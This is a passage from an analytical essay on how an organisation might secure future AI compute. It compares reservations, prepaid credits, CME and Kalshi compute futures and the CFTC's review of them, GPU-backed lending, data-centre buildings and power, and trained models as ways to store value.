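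In the full model, as a chip becomes obsolete, its hours lose value and a supplier that owns many such chips becomes more likely to fail. Customers therefore tend to lose their reservations when the hours are worth less, which makes the loss smaller, but they also recover less from the bankrupt company. Between 2022 and 2025, specialised neoclouds kept operating through large swings in H100 rents. The companies that failed, such as Compute North and Core Scientific, had roots in cryptocurrency mining.

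Compensation for outages is small. The paper puts Amazon's service credits at 10% to 25% of the monthly fee, while CoreWeave refunds the fee for any service it fails to deliver. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 costs about $2,000 a month, so Amazon's terms would return $200 to $500. Neither company's terms would cover the extra cost of finding a replacement chip during a shortage.

Prepaid credits in dollars avoid the problem of ageing chips, because the holder can spend them on whatever the provider offers at the time. But they don't protect against higher prices, and they earn no interest. If a bank pays 5%, the group would need a 22% discount on credits it planned to spend in five years to match a bank deposit. It would need a larger discount to make up for the risk that the provider fails, and credits that expired before year five would be useless.

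A credit could instead promise a fixed amount of calculation. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* reports that the Chinese company DataCanvas already bills customers in a unit equal to one hour of an A100's peak output, which is 312 trillion 16-bit calculations a second. A million units would take a million A100-hours or about 139,000 B200-hours, so the supplier could retire its A100s and deliver the units on B200s. Because the number of calculations is fixed, the holder's share of world compute would shrink as fast as if the holder owned idle chips.

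### What a future pays

A compute future fixes a price for GPU-hours in a later month. In May 2026 CME Group (2026), which runs several of the largest American futures exchanges, announced plans to launch such contracts with Silicon Data. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes one contract for the H100 and one for the B200, each covering 730 GPU-hours. Customers can trade contracts for months up to three years ahead. A one-cent change in the hourly price changes a contract's value by $7.30.

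Trading in each contract stops on the last business day of its month. The buyer then receives or pays the difference between the agreed price and Silicon Data's index, and no chips change hands. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* explains that the index tracks on-demand rental prices at neoclouds and excludes the hyperscalers.

Suppose a safety group needs 100 H100s for one month next year, or 73,000 GPU-hours. It buys 100 contracts at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

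| | Rents rise | Rents fall |
|---|---|---|
| Index at settlement | $4.50 | $1.50 |
| Cost of renting 73,000 hours | $328,500 | $109,500 |
| Payment from the futures | $146,000 received | $73,000 paid |
| Net cost | $182,500 | $182,500 |

The net cost is $2.50 an hour either way. CME's fees for a non-member add less than a cent. The exchange would collect losses as they arose, so the group would need spare cash if rents fell before its month began.

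The match is exact only if the group's supplier charges the index price. If the index settles at $4.50 and the supplier charges $5.00, the net cost rises to $3.00 an hour. There may also be no chips to rent. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand GPUs of every type were sold out in early 2026. In a market like that, the safety group would collect $146,000 but have no chips to run its tests on.

The consulting firm BCG recommends futures for work that can't be postponed but that any of several providers could do, and waiting for low spot prices when deadlines are flexible (*Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets*). A group that doesn't know when it will need compute fits neither case well. CME's contracts reach only three years ahead, so a group that waits five years would have to buy contracts for the later months as they became available, at prices it can't fix today.

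A futures contract with no end date, called a "perpetual," would remove that problem. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) describes a proposal for these contracts. Buyers and sellers of perpetuals make regular funding payments to each other, so the cost of holding one for five years is unknown at the start.

Chips also age while the contract runs. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) warns that with a new generation every 18 to 24 months, the chip behind a 12-month contract could be obsolete by delivery. "Obsolete" is too strong for the H100, given its rents in 2026. But a buyer who fixes a B200 price three years ahead would probably see one or two new generations arrive before then. If those pushed the B200's rent down, the buyer would have to pay more than the market price for old hardware.

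### Waiting for approval

CME had planned to start trading on 5 October 2026, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, had questions to settle first. In August it published its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), which expresses doubt that compute is yet standard enough, or traded openly enough, to support a futures market. The CFTC also asks how to stop a large provider from moving an index by changing its own advertised rates, which would change the payment on every contract.

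CME did not have approval in time for October, Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. The CFTC extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues". In mid-November CME's website still gave the launch as "later this year", pending review. *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026) listed two rival exchanges, Nodal and Architect, as still seeking approval on 18 November.

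On 14 July, the prediction market Kalshi launched weekly and monthly contracts on the rental prices of A100, H200 and B200 chips, according to Smalera (2026) in *Kalshi Priced Compute. OpenAI's Exposure May Be Different*. The contracts cover prices up to a year ahead and settle on Ornn's index. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, has asked why CME's product needs such a long review when Kalshi already sells a similar one, according to Bautzer (2026) in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*.

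A contract that delivered actual compute hours would be more useful to the safety group, but the CFTC expects most early contracts to settle in cash because delivering compute is difficult. Compute Desk, which supplies the index for Nodal's planned futures, raised $45 million in November partly to develop the technology for physical delivery.

### Why today's rent does not fix next year's

Duffy has called compute "the new oil of the 21st century". For pricing, electricity is a better comparison. Oil can sit in a tank, and this limits how far its future price can rise above today's:

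future price ≤ today's price × (1 + r) + cost of storage

Here r is the interest rate over the period. If the future price were higher, traders would buy oil now, store it and sell it forward at a guaranteed profit until the gap closed. Nobody can do this with GPU-hours. With the H100 renting at $2.74, neither a price of $5 nor one of $1.50 for next year would offer such a profit. The CFTC asks whether compute is storable, and cites its own earlier description of electricity as something people must use as they need it.

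The price agreed today for later compute depends on the rent people expect, plus or minus a premium for risk. If AI companies worried about rising rents outnumber chip owners worried about falling ones, the companies will pay more than the rent they expect, which makes the agreed price a poor forecast of rents. *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (Bandi, 2026) draws on this literature and cites Bessembinder and Lemmon's 2002 model of electricity forwards.

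There is a weaker link through contracts of different lengths. CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, hosts a forum post on how to work out a future rent from them. If a 12-month contract costs $6.00 an hour and a 24-month contract $5.50, the second year costs

2 × $5.50 − $6.00 = $5.00

A customer could secure that price by renting for two years and subletting the first year. This works only if the supplier allows subletting and the customer finds a tenant at $6.00.

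The reservation-pricing paper instead estimates how fast a chip's hours lose value once its successor is on sale. It uses 25% a year for the first two and a half years and 20% a year for the next two, based on the timing of new generations and their work per watt. Applying these rates to the H100's one-year contract price of $1.70 in October 2025 gives about $1.32 a year later. Customers actually paid about twice that, though this figure comes from a different index. The paper's rates account only for ageing, so they can't be used to predict a shortage.

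Over several years, rents should fall back toward the cost of owning and running new chips. For a B200, that cost is about $2.76 an hour, counting purchase price, interest, power and space. Its December spot rent of $8.92 can last only while buyers can't get enough chips or enough powered space to run them. A supplier quoting for 2030 should expect the gap between rent and cost to narrow somewhat, and a customer who fixes a price near $9 for that year is probably paying far too much.

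### What lenders will accept

A lender who accepts chips as security loses money if the borrower fails and the chips sell for less than the remaining debt. The lender's main protection is the advance rate, the share of the purchase price that it will finance. The next table shows the debt left on a $75,000 B200 if the borrower repays an equal part of the loan each year for four years.

| End of year | Advance rate 80% | Advance rate 50% |
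|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,000 | $37,500 |
| 1 | $45,000 | $28,100 |
| 2 | $30,000 | $18,800 |
| 3 | $15,000 | $9,400 |
| 4 | $0 | $0 |

If the chip lost half its price in the first year and the borrower then failed, the lender who lent 80% of the price would be $7,500 short, while the one who lent 50% would get everything back. In practice both would probably recover less, because chips sell at a discount outside their servers.

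A lender could cut its loans from 80% to 50% of a chip's resale price in a year of rising rents without having lost confidence in the chips. For example, if a B200 cost $30,000 and now resells for $47,400, an 80% loan at the old price was $24,000 and a 50% loan at the new price is $23,700. The lender is offering almost the same amount per chip and refusing to lend against the increase. That is sensible if the increase comes from a shortage, because borrowers are most likely to fail after rents have dropped, when the chips will also sell for less.

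Loans are usually repaid over three to five years, and CoreWeave uses contracted revenue as security. These terms are stronger evidence of lenders' trust in the tenant than in the chip. A loan that ran past year five with no tenant and no guarantee would be much better evidence of the chip's durability.

The resale guarantees that Jensen Huang described raise the same doubt. If Nvidia promised a lender $15,000 for a three-year-old B200 and the chip sold for $8,000, Nvidia would owe the other $7,000, so the lender would be relying on Nvidia's ability to pay rather than on the chip's value. Nvidia would also face these claims all at once, in a slump that was hurting its sales of new chips.

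Futures could change these terms. *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'* (Kutler, 2026) reports that the trader Don Wilson expects them to lower the cost of capital for compute. An owner who sold futures could fix part of its rental income for three years, which is most of the term of a typical loan. Wilson has a commercial interest in the product because his firm, DRW, backs Silicon Data, but the reasoning holds if enough people trade contracts for the later months.

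### Buildings and power connections

Chips are the part of a data centre that loses value fastest. At IREN's costs, they also make up about two-thirds of the spending on a new megawatt. The accounts of that megawatt would look very different after five years if its owner used a six-year life for the chips and Microsoft's new 25-year life for the building:

| | Cost | Book value after five years |
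|---|---|---|
| Chips | $29 million | $4.8 million |
| Building and power equipment | $15 million | $12.0 million |

The building would then make up more than two-thirds of the remaining value. With the 15-year life that Microsoft used until 2026, the building would be valued at $10 million, still twice as much as the chips. These are accounting estimates, and batteries and cooling pumps will wear out long before the walls.

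A megawatt of power also provides more compute as chips improve. A megawatt of B200s can do about 63% more 16-bit calculations than a megawatt of H100s. If compute per watt improved 1.4-fold a year (an illustrative rate) while world compute grew 2.5-fold a year, an owner who kept the same power supply and always filled it with the latest chips would have 5.5% of their original share of world compute after five years, compared with 1% for an owner who kept the original chips.

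The first owner would have to keep paying for chips, though, and a single purchase of enough B200s to use all of the group's own power supply would cost $535 million. In year five, the group would hold a place to put chips, which is valuable if space is scarce then but much less valuable if chips are scarce. Newer racks may also need liquid cooling that an older hall doesn't have.

In the meantime, the group could lease the space to other chip owners until year five. At $0.40 an hour per H100 for power and space, a landlord would take in at most $2.7 million a year per megawatt, before maintenance. The building would take more than five years to pay for itself, compared with about one year for a B200 rented out at December's spot price. A landlord would miss most of the profit from a shortage but risk much less when it ends.

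### Models and findings

The group could also spend its compute now and keep what it produces. A trained model is a file that costs almost nothing to store and will work exactly the same in year five as it did on the first day.

The cost of training a model equal to an existing one falls about 4.5-fold a year if hardware improves 1.49-fold a year per dollar and training methods improve threefold. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million would cost $22 million to match after one year, $5 million after two and about $56,000 after five. The five-year figure is very uncertain. It could be as low as $2,000 if methods improve sixfold a year, or as high as $430,000 if they improve twofold. Even at the slowest of these rates, the cost of matching the model falls far faster than the value of an H100 over the same period. The model's market price could also drop to nothing overnight if someone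 released an equally good one for free.

A group might still want its own model because no supplier can withdraw it or change how it behaves. But the group would need chips to run it, so owning a model can't replace a claim on compute.

Research findings can last much longer. If the drug-screening agency learns that a compound kills a parasite, that will still be true when chips are faster, although it will be cheaper for others to discover. The agency can sell a patent on the compound and spend the money on GPU-hours, but the patent's price will depend on the market for the drug, not on how much computing went into finding it.

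A more efficient method works a little like stored compute. One that cuts the calculations in a job by 10% is as good as an 11% larger fleet, until someone finds a better one. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the rest of the field makes that much progress in about five weeks.

An undecided group has to choose a research question before it knows what it wants. Some answers, such as which AI systems it can trust to act on its behalf, would help with almost any aim. Others would matter only to members whose aims the group later rejects, and the group can't turn those answers back into the GPU-hours it spent on them.
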